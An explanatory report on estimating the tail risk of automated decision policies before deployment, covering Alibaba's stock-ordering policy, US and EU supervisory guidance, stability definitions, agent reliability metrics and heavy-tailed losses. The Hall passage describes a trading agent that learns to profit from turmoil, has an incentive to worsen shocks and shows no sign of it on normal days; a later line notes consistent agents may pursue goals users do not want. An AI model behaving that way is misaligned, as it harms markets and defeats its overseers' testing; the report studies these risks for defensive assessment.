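# Assessing the tail risk of automated decision policies before deployment

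## What is an automated decision policy, and what is being assessed?

An automated decision policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into an action, without a person approving each action first. The policy can be a few lines of hand-written logic or a neural network fitted to millions of past cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a ride-hailing company whose software matches drivers to passengers every two seconds, and a controller that adjusts a large building's cooling plant every five minutes.

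Such a policy may do well on most days but occasionally take an absurd action or cause a loss far larger than usual. Statisticians call the worst outcomes the tail of a distribution, and tail risk is the harm that can come from them. Assessing it before deployment means estimating how bad and how frequent those outcomes could be before the policy makes decisions with real consequences. Firms want these estimates for their own reasons, and supervisors, the public authorities that examine how firms manage the risks of their systems, increasingly ask for them.

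### A rule that orders stock

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a large real-world example of an automated decision policy, which restocks the goods Alibaba itself sells on its shopping platform Tmall. The policy covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, and must regularly make a separate decision for each of over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

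For each combination the policy takes in the stock on hand, the stock already ordered but still on its way, and 190 numbers about the product and its market, such as recent sales and coming promotions. Its output, the *action*, is the number of units to order. Orders typically go out every four or seven days and arrive five or seven days later. A *run* is one complete trial of the policy, from a starting situation to an outcome; here it follows one product for 90 days. (Some papers say episode, trajectory or rollout.)

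The *loss* is the harm or cost of a decision or a run, as a number where higher is worse. The textbook loss for stock-keeping adds up, over the days of the run:

loss for one day = b × (units customers wanted but could not buy) + h × (units left over)

In their simulated experiments, Xie and colleagues set b to 0.9 and h to 0.1, so a missed sale costs nine times as much as a unit left on the shelf overnight. Alibaba itself combines the share of days that end out of stock with the average time goods sit in the warehouse instead of using this formula, because nobody there can say with confidence what b and h should be. An assessor has to choose how to measure loss before looking for large losses, and two reasonable choices may rank the same runs differently.

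The same terms apply to other systems. A trading algorithm observes prices and its current holdings, and its actions are orders to buy or sell. A run might be one trading day, and the loss might be the money lost, with a gain counted as a negative loss. For a driving system, the actions are steering and braking commands, a run is a trip, and the loss might measure the severity of any collision. A language-model agent uses the kind of model behind chatbots to carry out tasks by sending messages, operating software or spending money, and each such step is an action. A run may be a single task or several months of business. *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) describes an agent of the latter kind, which manages a café in Stockholm and handles "everything from hiring staff to ordering supplies".

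### Forecasts and decisions

A prediction model estimates, say, that customers will want 120 umbrellas next week, while a policy outputs the order itself, which spends money and brings in goods. One system often contains both. For example, under an older method at Alibaba called predict-then-optimize, engineers estimated a demand model from recent sales and then computed the best order for that estimate. The demand model alone is a predictor, but together with the ordering step it forms a policy, so the assessment has to cover both.

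Accuracy in the first part does not guarantee good results from the whole. Rawat reports experiments that Lambert and colleagues ran with a simulated running robot. The correlation between how well a model of the robot fitted the data and the resulting policy's score fell as low as 0.07. Lambert and colleagues could also alter a model so that the policy's score halved while the model fitted the data as well as before.

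An order also creates feedback, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect the rain. The order changes the stock, which is part of the input to the next order. Poor ordering can even look like weak demand in the data, because once a shelf is empty, the shop records no sales to later customers. Alibaba has to estimate the missing demand by extrapolating from when the stock ran out.

### How small errors build up

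Rawat simulates a fishery in which the fish stock starts at 10 units and can regrow by at most 1 unit per step. One policy maximises the profit of the current step and ignores the state of the stock, though the simulation caps its catch at 1.5 units per step. No single catch looks alarming, and while the fish last this policy earns more than one that plans ahead, so a ten-step trial would have favoured it. The stock collapses within roughly fifteen steps, and for the rest of the 500 steps the policy earns about a sixth as much per step as the one that plans ahead.

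Errors build up in another way when engineers train a policy to imitate an expert's recorded decisions. The training data then contain only situations that the expert encountered. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small error takes a robot into a state the expert rarely visited, where the policy's output is less reliable and further errors follow.

Researchers have studied how fast this grows in theory as well as by experiment. If each error added only its own loss, the total would rise in proportion to the length of the run, which *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) counts as no compounding. The barrier in its title is growth with the square of the length, so a run twice as long has four times the loss. Continuous actions such as steering angles can be worse still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation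 Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks in which an early error can grow by a factor of 17/16 at each step until it reaches a ceiling. That is about 6% per step, or a factor of roughly 400 over 100 steps. These tasks are deliberately difficult, and a delivery robot may never meet one, but they show that multiplying the error of single actions by the number of actions is not a reliable way to estimate the total loss.

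### Reinforcement learning

Many experiments on rare failures use policies trained by reinforcement learning. A learning program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward, which is higher when things go better and so works as a loss with its sign reversed. The program adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and repeats this over thousands or millions of runs. The goal is to maximize the expected reward, which is the average total reward over all the runs the policy might produce, often with later rewards counting for less. This goal gives no special weight to the worst runs. Xie and colleagues note that, by chance, two training attempts with identical settings can yield policies of different quality. After training, engineers usually stop updating the policy and deploy it.

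### Twenty losses

Suppose we run an ordering rule 20 times in a simulator and list the loss from each run in euros, from smallest to largest. The numbers are invented.

| Position in the ranking | Losses (euros) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 64 |
| 6 to 10 | 15, 16, 17, 18, 18 | 84 |
| 11 to 15 | 19, 20, 21, 22, 24 | 106 |
| 16 to 20 | 25, 27, 30, 64, 400 | 546 |
| All 20 | | 800 |

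A *distribution* specifies which losses can occur and how often, and these 20 losses are a sample from one. Their *average* is 800 / 20 = 40 euros, but 18 of the 20 runs cost 30 euros or less. Without the last run, the average would be about 21 euros.

A *quantile* marks a position in the ranking. The 50% quantile, or median, is 18 euros here, because half the runs cost that or less. The 90% quantile is 30 euros. The *tail* is the part of the ranking beyond a chosen quantile. With a tail fraction of 10%, it is the worst tenth of cases, here the runs that cost 64 and 400 euros, which average 232 euros. In finance, the 30 is called the value at risk and the 232 the conditional value at risk. If the most expensive run had cost 4,000 euros instead of 400, the overall average would have risen from 40 to 220 euros and the tail average from 232 to 2,032, but the median and the 90% quantile would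 not have changed.

When a text measures success instead of loss, the worst runs are at the low end of the ranking. *Policy Validation*, a 2022 textbook chapter on checking policies before use, mentions the fifth percentile and the mean of the values below it. In its main example, a warning system tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches head-on. The loss for each run is 1 if the two aircraft end up within 50 metres of each other and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the failure probability, the chance that a run ends in an outcome defined beforehand as unacceptable. The better of the chapter's two policies had 3 collisions in 10,000 simulated runs, an average loss of 0.0003.

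All these figures depend on the test distribution, which is the mix of situations the test runs are drawn from. Twenty runs from quiet spring weeks include no Christmas rush, so the tail risk estimated from them may be much too low.

### Extreme actions and extreme losses

Actions also have a distribution, and its tail need not match the tail of the losses. Suppose a product sells 10 units a day and has the costs from the formula above. If a faulty rule orders 1,000 units, 990 remain that evening, at a cost of 99. There is no further cost if the supplier takes them back in the morning. If the rule instead orders the usual 10 units on a day when customers want 1,000, the shop misses 990 sales at a cost of 891, nine times the loss from the order of 1,000.

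Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, put an agent based on Google's Gemini model in charge of the Stockholm café in April 2026, and the agent took several extreme actions. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it ordered 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's own account of 120 eggs ordered for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee blamed the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once, because the agent has no record of earlier orders once they drop out of that text. Alibaba's policy, by contrast, receives information about the goods already on order as part of its input for every decision.

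The cost of these orders is less clear. Landymore blames needless supplies for the loss of more than three quarters of a budget of about 21,000 US dollars. The Associated Press report in Arab Times (2026) attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs, which is easier to believe because gloves and eggs are cheap. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was selling fewer than ten items or orders on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings. Low sales and model fees are enough to explain a loss like that, without any strange orders. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) recounts a case where the damage was limited to four cartons of eggs, 72 in all, which another agent bought for its owner although they were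 not on the shopping list.

Ordinary actions that lead to extreme losses are harder to detect, because a check on the size of actions would not flag them. The aircraft warning system routinely issues instructions to climb, but if one comes too late, the aircraft cannot accelerate fast enough and may collide even under the best available policy. The fishery's catch of 1.5 units would also pass such a check.

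Design can reduce the tail of actions. Xie and colleagues have their network output a target for total stock. The system subtracts the stock on hand or on the way and orders the difference, or nothing if the difference is negative. This discourages large orders when the warehouse is already full, but does not rule them out because, as they point out, the network could in principle learn to undo the subtraction. Even a hard cap on orders would not change the loss of 891 in the example.

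### What there is to examine before deployment

The most direct object of study is the policy itself. An assessor can feed it inputs to see what it would do in a given situation and whether a slightly different input would change that. The results apply only to the version tested, and some policies change often. Alibaba aims to retrain its policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, and a hotel-pricing system in Rawat's survey kept updating itself from each completed day of bookings while in use.

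An assessor who can read off a policy's actions still needs a simulator, a program that imitates the environment, to find out their consequences. The assessor can then estimate the losses at the end of whole runs, assuming the real environment behaves like the simulated one. The estimates may be wrong if it behaves differently. For example, Xie and colleagues train with fixed delivery times and acknowledge that a policy fitted to them may keep too little stock if real deliveries are highly irregular.

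Records of past decisions come from the real environment, but another policy or a person made those decisions. They are evidence of how the new policy would have performed in conditions that did occur. This is fairly easy to estimate for stock ordering, because customer demand depends little on what the warehouse ordered. Alibaba, for example, replayed the demand for 5,000 products from February to April 2025, months after the period it had used for training. Pricing is harder, because records don't show how customers would have responded to a price that nobody charged. According to Rawat, a team that set prices on Tmall counted a recorded outcome only where the recorded price was close to the one its new policy would have set.

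Finally, a limited trial lets the policy act for real on a small part of the business and measures actual outcomes at that scale. In July 2024 Alibaba tried its policy on 10% of its imported products. The share of days out of stock fell by 0.83 percentage points, and goods spent 9.53 fewer days in the warehouse. But the company had picked products with plenty of room for improvement. When the policy took over all imported products in April 2025, goods spent one day less in the warehouse than in a simulation of the old method, and there was no distinguishable change in stockouts. All of these figures are averages over products, so a few disastrous orders among so many would hardly have changed them.

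## What do supervisors mean by a stable policy?

There is no single official definition of a stable policy. Financial supervisors come closest in their guidance on bank models and trading algorithms, but they write about testing, validation and control of changes, and leave firms to infer what a cleared policy would look like. Control theorists, statisticians and AI engineers each define stability differently. An assessor has to build a definition from their work and the supervisors' guidance.

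### US guidance on bank models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 US guidance on model risk. The new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates".

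A policy outputs actions, so it doesn't fit this definition neatly. A program that estimates a borrower's chance of default is clearly a model. The step that turns the estimate into a credit limit may not be, because the agencies exclude rule-based software with no such theory behind it. But they count losses from decisions based on a model's output as model risk, so a bank that examined only the estimates would miss part of that risk.

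The agencies treat testing as part of development and use the term for checks on whether the model performs as intended. Developers might try the model on data they did not use to fit it, including data from a later period, or see what happens under different assumptions. Validation normally comes before first use and examines the model's design, data and limitations. The agencies want critical analysis from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. If an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

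Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. A bank might replay past data or study the outliers. The bank looks for material errors, or for persistent deviations beyond thresholds it sets itself. A single disastrous order could count as a material error. But the agencies specify no tail measure or number of tests, and a bank could base all its thresholds on average error. A new policy also has no real outcomes of its own before deployment, except those from a limited trial.

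The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than US$30 billion in assets.

They also exclude generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions, because both are new and changing quickly. Other kinds of AI remain covered. The exclusion is in a footnote that does not define where agentic AI begins. The agent that runs the Stockholm café is surely outside the guidance, but a trading policy trained by reinforcement learning also acts without approval, and a bank could argue that the policy is covered or that it is excluded.

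The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, would come "in the near future". The request does not appear in its *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December.

The OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework, dated 4 November, that applies mainly to the systems the April guidance leaves out. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC suggests that banks may classify uses of AI by their possible consequences, the agency given to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. This approach suits automated policies better than the April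 definition, under which the simple agent might not count as a model. But the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### Testing trading algorithms again after they change

European supervisors write about systems that take actions, such as trading algorithms. On 26 February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a briefing for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. ESMA (2026) describes it as a non-binding tool that complements existing requirements. The requirements that bind firms come from MiFID II, the main EU law on trading in financial instruments, and RTS 6, a set of detailed rules under it.

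ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines an algorithm as a set of computerised instructions that determines at least one parameter of an order by itself, such as its timing, price or quantity. A strategy is decision logic that pursues a trading objective through one or more algorithms and must result in trading behaviour that a supervisor can observe. ESMA defines the terms because firms have to test each strategy, and some might treat many markets as one strategy while others claim to have thousands. A test of one very broad strategy could easily miss a market in which the strategy behaves badly.

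Firms must test each strategy before deployment and again after every material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the strategy's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. ESMA says retesting would be good practice after changes such as new decision rules, a move into new markets, a replaced data feed or the retraining of a machine-learning component, so a policy can need new tests even when its code has not changed.

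ESMA warns twice that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm retrains an ordering policy every six weeks, and each new version orders 2% more than the one before in the same situation. If the firm runs its full tests only after a change of 5% or more, no single retraining triggers them. After nine retrainings, or about a year, the policy orders almost 20% more than the version the firm tested. The firm would notice this if it compared each version with the last fully tested one instead of the one just before it.

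Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue more broadly that traditional model validation in finance assumes a model will behave consistently from one review to the next, which a continuously retrained policy does not. In their hypothetical example, a hedge fund retrains a trading model every month on top of a language model from an outside supplier. The supplier's next upgrade could shift the fund's distribution of returns without triggering any alert, since no single component is broken. They mainly criticize the 2011 US guidance. Both that guidance and its replacement include ongoing monitoring, but monitoring reveals a change only after the new version has started to trade, so it cannot replace a test before each release.

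RTS 6 also requires a stress test of capacity. ESMA explains that a firm's systems should be able to process twice the highest volume of the previous six months. This tests only whether the systems can handle the load, so a policy that sells everything at any price could easily pass. ESMA also wants evidence that systems can withstand market stress, but its passage on stress testing gives no comparable figure for the quality of decisions under stress.

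### How a policy reacts to shocks

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made an early statement on the decisions themselves in his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, which gave his personal views. Hall (2024) considers "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out trading strategies. He describes a system as stable if it absorbs an external shock and unstable if it amplifies the shock.

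Hall starts from a well-known weakness of image classifiers. In 2014 researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network classified it as a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A manager who saw the flip would struggle to tell whether the network had made an error or found something important in the prices.

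Hall therefore proposes that firms train such agents extensively and test them in simulated markets with other agents, under strict limits on risk and losses. Firms should build stress scenarios by searching for inputs that cause trouble, because a neural network may not respond smoothly between the cases they try. Besides the agent's profits and solvency, the tests should examine its "reaction function", meaning how its actions depend on what it observes. One reason is that an agent that has learned to profit from turmoil would have an incentive to make a shock worse, but might show no sign of this on a normal day. Hall wants testing to continue after deployment, since further training can overwrite what a network learned earlier.

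Hall was describing possible future systems and had not seen these failures in the market. His speech is not a rule either, but it adds sensitivity to small input changes and behaviour under shocks to the criteria in the US and EU texts. He also points out that stability has a drawback. An agent that hardly adjusts to new information may fail when the environment changes, although one that adjusts quickly may overreact.

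### Returning to equilibrium

In control theory, an equilibrium is a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. Roughly, the equilibrium is stable if the system stays close to it after a small push, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it.

Take a controller that heats or cools a building. At each step it corrects the gap between the actual temperature and the target by a factor k, so that

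next gap = (1 − k) × current gap

The gap shrinks towards zero whenever k lies between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, a gap of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. With k = 2.5, the controller overcorrects, and the gap goes from 4 to −6, then 9, then −13.5. The imitation-learning tasks in which an error can grow by a factor of 17/16 at each step are unstable in the same sense.

This definition makes Hall's idea of absorbing a shock precise, but a system can meet it and still settle at a bad equilibrium. For example, a building that always returns to 35 degrees has a stable temperature, even if that is uncomfortable for the people inside. The definition also applies only when there is a state to return to. A credit policy that decides each application separately may have no such state, and a trading policy faces prices that never settle.

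### Learning from slightly different data

Algorithmic stability concerns the training procedure that produces a policy. In *Stable Policy Learning*, Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026) study policies that a researcher learns from one randomised experiment and then applies to a whole population. A different random sample of participants would have led to a somewhat different policy, and an unlucky sample can lead to a bad one.

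They call the average outcome in the population under a policy its welfare. The stability parameter β is the largest change in the learned policy's welfare that can result from replacing one participant in the experiment, whoever that participant is and whatever the rest of the sample looks like. With n independent participants, they prove that

variance of welfare across possible samples ≤ nβ² / 4

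probability that welfare falls at least t below its average ≤ exp(−2t² / (nβ²))

Suppose a shop tests a discount on 10,000 customers, measures welfare as profit per customer in euros, and uses a training procedure with β = 0.001. Then nβ² is 0.01, and the standard deviation of welfare is at most 0.05 euros. The chance that the learned policy earns at least 0.20 euros per customer below the procedure's average is at most exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. If β were 0.01, the bound would be 92%, which is too high to be useful.

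Barnhard and colleagues also propose a way to make a procedure more stable. Their method learns a yes-or-no decision from each of many subsamples, and the share of "yes" votes becomes the probability of treatment (here, the discount). Each customer is in only some of the subsamples, so replacing one customer can change only the votes from those subsamples. Making the subsamples smaller limits each customer's influence further, but it can also reduce average welfare because each vote is based on less data.

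These results are useful for an assessor who worries that a policy owes its quality to luck in the training data. They have two limitations for tail risk. First, welfare here is an average over the population, so a procedure can be very stable while its policies ruin one customer in 100,000. Second, routine retraining replaces far more than one data point. On Alibaba's schedule, nearly half of the training data is new each time. If 4,700 of the 10,000 customers in the example changed, the guaranteed limit on the change in welfare would rise from 0.001 to 4.70 euros per customer. The actual change would probably be much smaller, but the shop would have to measure it.

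### Reliability of AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures the reliability of language-model agents by drawing on practices from aviation, nuclear power and railways, where engineers have long tested systems whose rare failures can kill. It divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in all, each scored from 0 to 1.

Consistency means that an agent behaves alike when it repeats a task under identical conditions. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a task, then

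outcome consistency for the task = (2p − 1)²

With five runs per task, the possible scores are:

| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

Rabanser and colleagues want to separate reliability from ability, so they treat an agent that always fails as no less consistent than one that always succeeds. Other metrics measure how much the types and order of the agent's actions, and its costs, vary across runs.

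Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The alterations are tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their instructions scores 0.75.

Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The summary score is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is 90% confident and fails has a squared error of 0.81 on that task.

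Safety, in their narrow sense, means that the harm stays limited when something goes wrong:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A violation is a breach of a rule fixed in advance, such as a ban on changing a booking without permission. A language model judges each run and rates violations as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1).

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because violations are a tail phenomenon, and an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Such an agent has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. They recommend treating any decline in safety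 as a hard constraint instead.

The safety score is itself an average, so an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. The separate figures for frequency and severity distinguish the two agents, but the severity scale stops at "high", so a wrong refund of 1,000 euros and one of a million could receive the same weight. An assessor interested in the tail would want to know the size of each loss.

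The results, published in 2026, cover 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline, with five runs of each. Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the research tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

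These findings do not cover models released since, and 26 tasks are few for judging rare violations. The agents also ran at the setting that minimises randomness in their output, so they may be less consistent in ordinary use.

### A working definition

The following definition of *supervisory stability* is a synthesis of these sources, and no supervisor has adopted it. Before testing, the firm records the exact version of the policy, its intended use, the measure of loss, the test distribution, and limits on actions and losses. The policy is stable for that use if it meets four requirements:

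1. Over many repeated runs, both from identical starting situations and from new ones drawn from the test distribution, its actions and losses stay within the limits.
2. Small changes of input that should not matter, such as a minimal price movement or a reworded request, do not push its actions or losses outside the limits. The assessor searches for the most harmful small changes as well as trying random ones.
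3. Under stressed conditions, including extreme markets and failed data feeds, its losses stay within limits set for those conditions, and its actions do not make the shock worse.
4. After each retraining or other material change, the new version meets the first three requirements before it goes live. The firm also compares it with the last version that passed the full tests.

The first requirement comes mainly from Rabanser and colleagues, the search for harmful inputs and the test for amplified shocks from Hall, and the retesting from ESMA. The practice of stating the purpose first and comparing results with thresholds comes from the US guidance. A limit on rare outcomes has to include a frequency, because no finite number of runs can show that something never happens. For example, the limit could be a loss above 10,000 euros in no more than one run in 100,000.

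The second requirement allows some abrupt changes of action. When two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, climbing and descending may be equally safe, so a difference of one metre can reasonably flip the advice with hardly any change in the risk of collision. Barnhard and colleagues similarly define stability by the welfare of a policy, so changes in individual decisions may offset each other. A firm needs a separate limit on actions where an extreme action is harmful in itself or where the firm's loss measure might miss the harm.

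### Stable but bad

A stable policy can still make bad decisions every time. An ordering rule that never orders anything takes the same action in every run, whatever the input, and retraining doesn't change it. In Barnhard and colleagues' terms, a procedure that ignores its data has a β of exactly zero. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not want.

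The definition partly addresses this objection because it limits the size of losses as well as their variation. If customers want 10 units a day and each missed sale costs 0.9, the rule that never orders loses 9 every day. If the loss limit is 5, this rule fails the first requirement, however steady its losses are. The firm can set the limit based on what its current method loses in the same tests.

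This answer works only if the loss includes the harm in question. Suppose a lender measures loss as unpaid debt, and its policy rejects every applicant from one town, including many who would have repaid. Unpaid debt stays low, so the policy can meet all four requirements, and more runs would not reveal the problem. Questioning the choice of loss is a task for the independent experts who examine a model's design under the US guidance.

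## How can a good average hide rare extreme actions or losses?

Suppose a firm has to choose between two trading policies. Policy A gains 0.95 euros on every decision. Policy B gains 1.10 euros on almost every decision, but one decision in 10,000, at random, loses 1,000 euros. B's true average is

0.9999 × 1.10 − 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 1.00 euros per decision

so B beats A on average.

The firm tests each policy on 1,000 decisions. The chance that B's test contains no large loss is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. In that case, all 1,000 results are identical, so the firm measures an average of 1.10 euros with the usual margin of error at zero. If the test contains one large loss, the measured average drops to about 0.10 euros and B looks far worse than A. No test of this length can produce the true average of 1.00 euros. After deployment, a million decisions will contain about 100 of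 these losses.

In the example, the average can hide B's large losses for two reasons. First, even the true average hardly reflects them. The losses of 1,000 euros lower it by only 0.10 euros, so a policy that gained 1.00 euros every time would have practically the same average as B. Second, the test may not include a large loss at all. A longer test makes it more likely that one will appear, but the average will still hardly reflect it. A tail measure gives large losses more weight, but only if the test includes them. In a test without a large loss, even the worst tenth of B's decisions shows a gain of 1.10 euros.

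*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives a real example of the weighting fault in policies that learn from preferences between answers. Some of these policies had high average win rates against their opponents, but their win rates collapsed on the worst prompts. The average hid these failures even though they were in the test data.

### Heavy-tailed losses

B's large loss is always 1,000 euros, so a single one reveals its size. Real losses vary, and some have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which losses many times larger than usual are still common enough to matter. Suppose B's large losses instead start at 200 euros and follow a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed model:

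probability that a large loss exceeds x = (200 / x)^1.25

These losses still average 1,000 euros, but half are below about 350 euros and only 13% exceed 1,000. A test that happens to catch one will therefore usually understate the problem. The largest 1% of these losses, about one decision in a million, account for 40% of the total amount lost.

Collecting more data also reduces the error of the average more slowly when losses have a heavy tail. To halve the typical error, a firm needs about 32 times as many losses from this Pareto distribution, compared with four times as many when losses have no heavy tail. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, bases a measure of heavy tails on this effect. It runs from 0 for the normal distribution to 1 for the most extreme case, and is higher when averages settle more slowly as the sample grows.

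Two policies can also seem alike until conditions become extreme. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used two methods to train neural networks to hedge (trade to offset the risk of another position). The policies behaved similarly in normal conditions, but one method led to lower losses in extreme scenarios. An assessor who tested only normal conditions would have had little reason to prefer either policy.

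### Why training favours policies like B

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes expected reward, so with unlimited data it would choose B over A. The rare loss would have to exceed about 1,500 euros to reverse that choice. With limited data, even a larger loss may not reverse it. If the loss were 5,000 euros, B's true average would be only 0.60, but nine out of ten batches of 1,000 decisions would still average 1.10.

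Many investors judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to penalize risk. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) worked out how a manager with no skill can maximize the ratio. The best fixed strategy involves selling options, including puts, which insure the buyer against a fall in prices. The seller collects regular premiums and occasionally takes a large loss when prices crash. In a short record without a crash, the premiums look like profit at almost no risk.

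In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) argues that standard risk tools miss many such exposures. Lo invented a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that follows a simple rule for selling puts. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, the rule would have turned US$100 million in 1992 into $2.7 billion by 1999, with a gain in every year. The same sum in the S&P 500 share index would have grown to $367 million. Goetzmann and colleagues also describe a real hedge fund that sold puts and promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets. One investor, the Chicago Art Institute, lost nearly $43 million.

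Policies that keep learning during use can have hidden tails for another reason. Suppose a website repeatedly chooses one of several adverts, observes the response and updates its estimates. Researchers call this a bandit problem, and they measure *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms with the lowest possible average regret, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices. They proved that, for most continuous rewards, large regrets follow roughly

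probability that regret exceeds x ≈ 1 / x

so a regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. Large regret most likely begins with bad luck. The best option does poorly in its first few trials, and the algorithm then rarely tries it again. These algorithms keep average regret low by spending few trials on options that look bad, which is also why they take so long to correct this mistake.

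A good average does not require a heavy tail. Fan and Glynn show that doubling the amount of exploration reduces the probability of regret above x from about 1/x to about 1/x² or less. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) presents an algorithm that explores more at the start and less near the end. Its average regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices T, which is nearly the best possible guarantee across all problems, and the probability of regret proportional to T falls exponentially with the square root of T. But the paper proves that no algorithm can combine such a light tail with logarithmic average regret, so developers who insist on the lowest average have to accept a heavy tail.

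Retraining a policy adds a risk that an assessor cannot see in any single version of it. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, describe a retailer that bases its orders on past sales. After a slow year, it orders too little and then runs out of stock in an ordinary week.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm retrains an ordering rule ten times. Nine versions lose 10 euros in most runs and 20 in their worst tenth. The other version learned from an unlucky sample and loses 100 in most runs and 200 in its worst tenth. The average of the ten worst-tenth figures is 38 euros. But if the firm pools all the runs, the worst tenth consists entirely of the unlucky version's runs, which lose 110 euros on average. The overall average loss is 20.9 euros either way, so it doesn't show this difference. Besbes and Rieger compared learned policies with an ideal one that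 knows the true distribution. In their numerical examples, the additional risk captured by pooling made up about 74% to 97% of the gap in tail performance.

Errors in a simulator can mislead training too. In *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2025) trained trading agents in a neural network's imitation of an artificial options market. The artificial market offered no riskless profits, but errors in the imitation created apparent ones. Zhang proves that, under certain assumptions, maximizing reward pushes an agent towards these false profits. Penalizing agents for violating the market's pricing rules did not solve the problem. These agents made no profit on average and coped worse with shocks than a strategy that never traded.

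### Limits on average cost

Developers often train a policy to maximize reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, called cost, below a limit, which usually applies to the average cost over many runs. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, point out that a policy with no cost in 95% of runs and a cost of L in the other 5% meets the limit as long as 0.05 × L is within it. With a limit of 25, L can be as high as 500. A common training method raises the penalty on cost when the average is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. It therefore makes the same adjustment for two policies with the same average cost, even if one spreads its cost evenly and the other concentrates it in a few runs.

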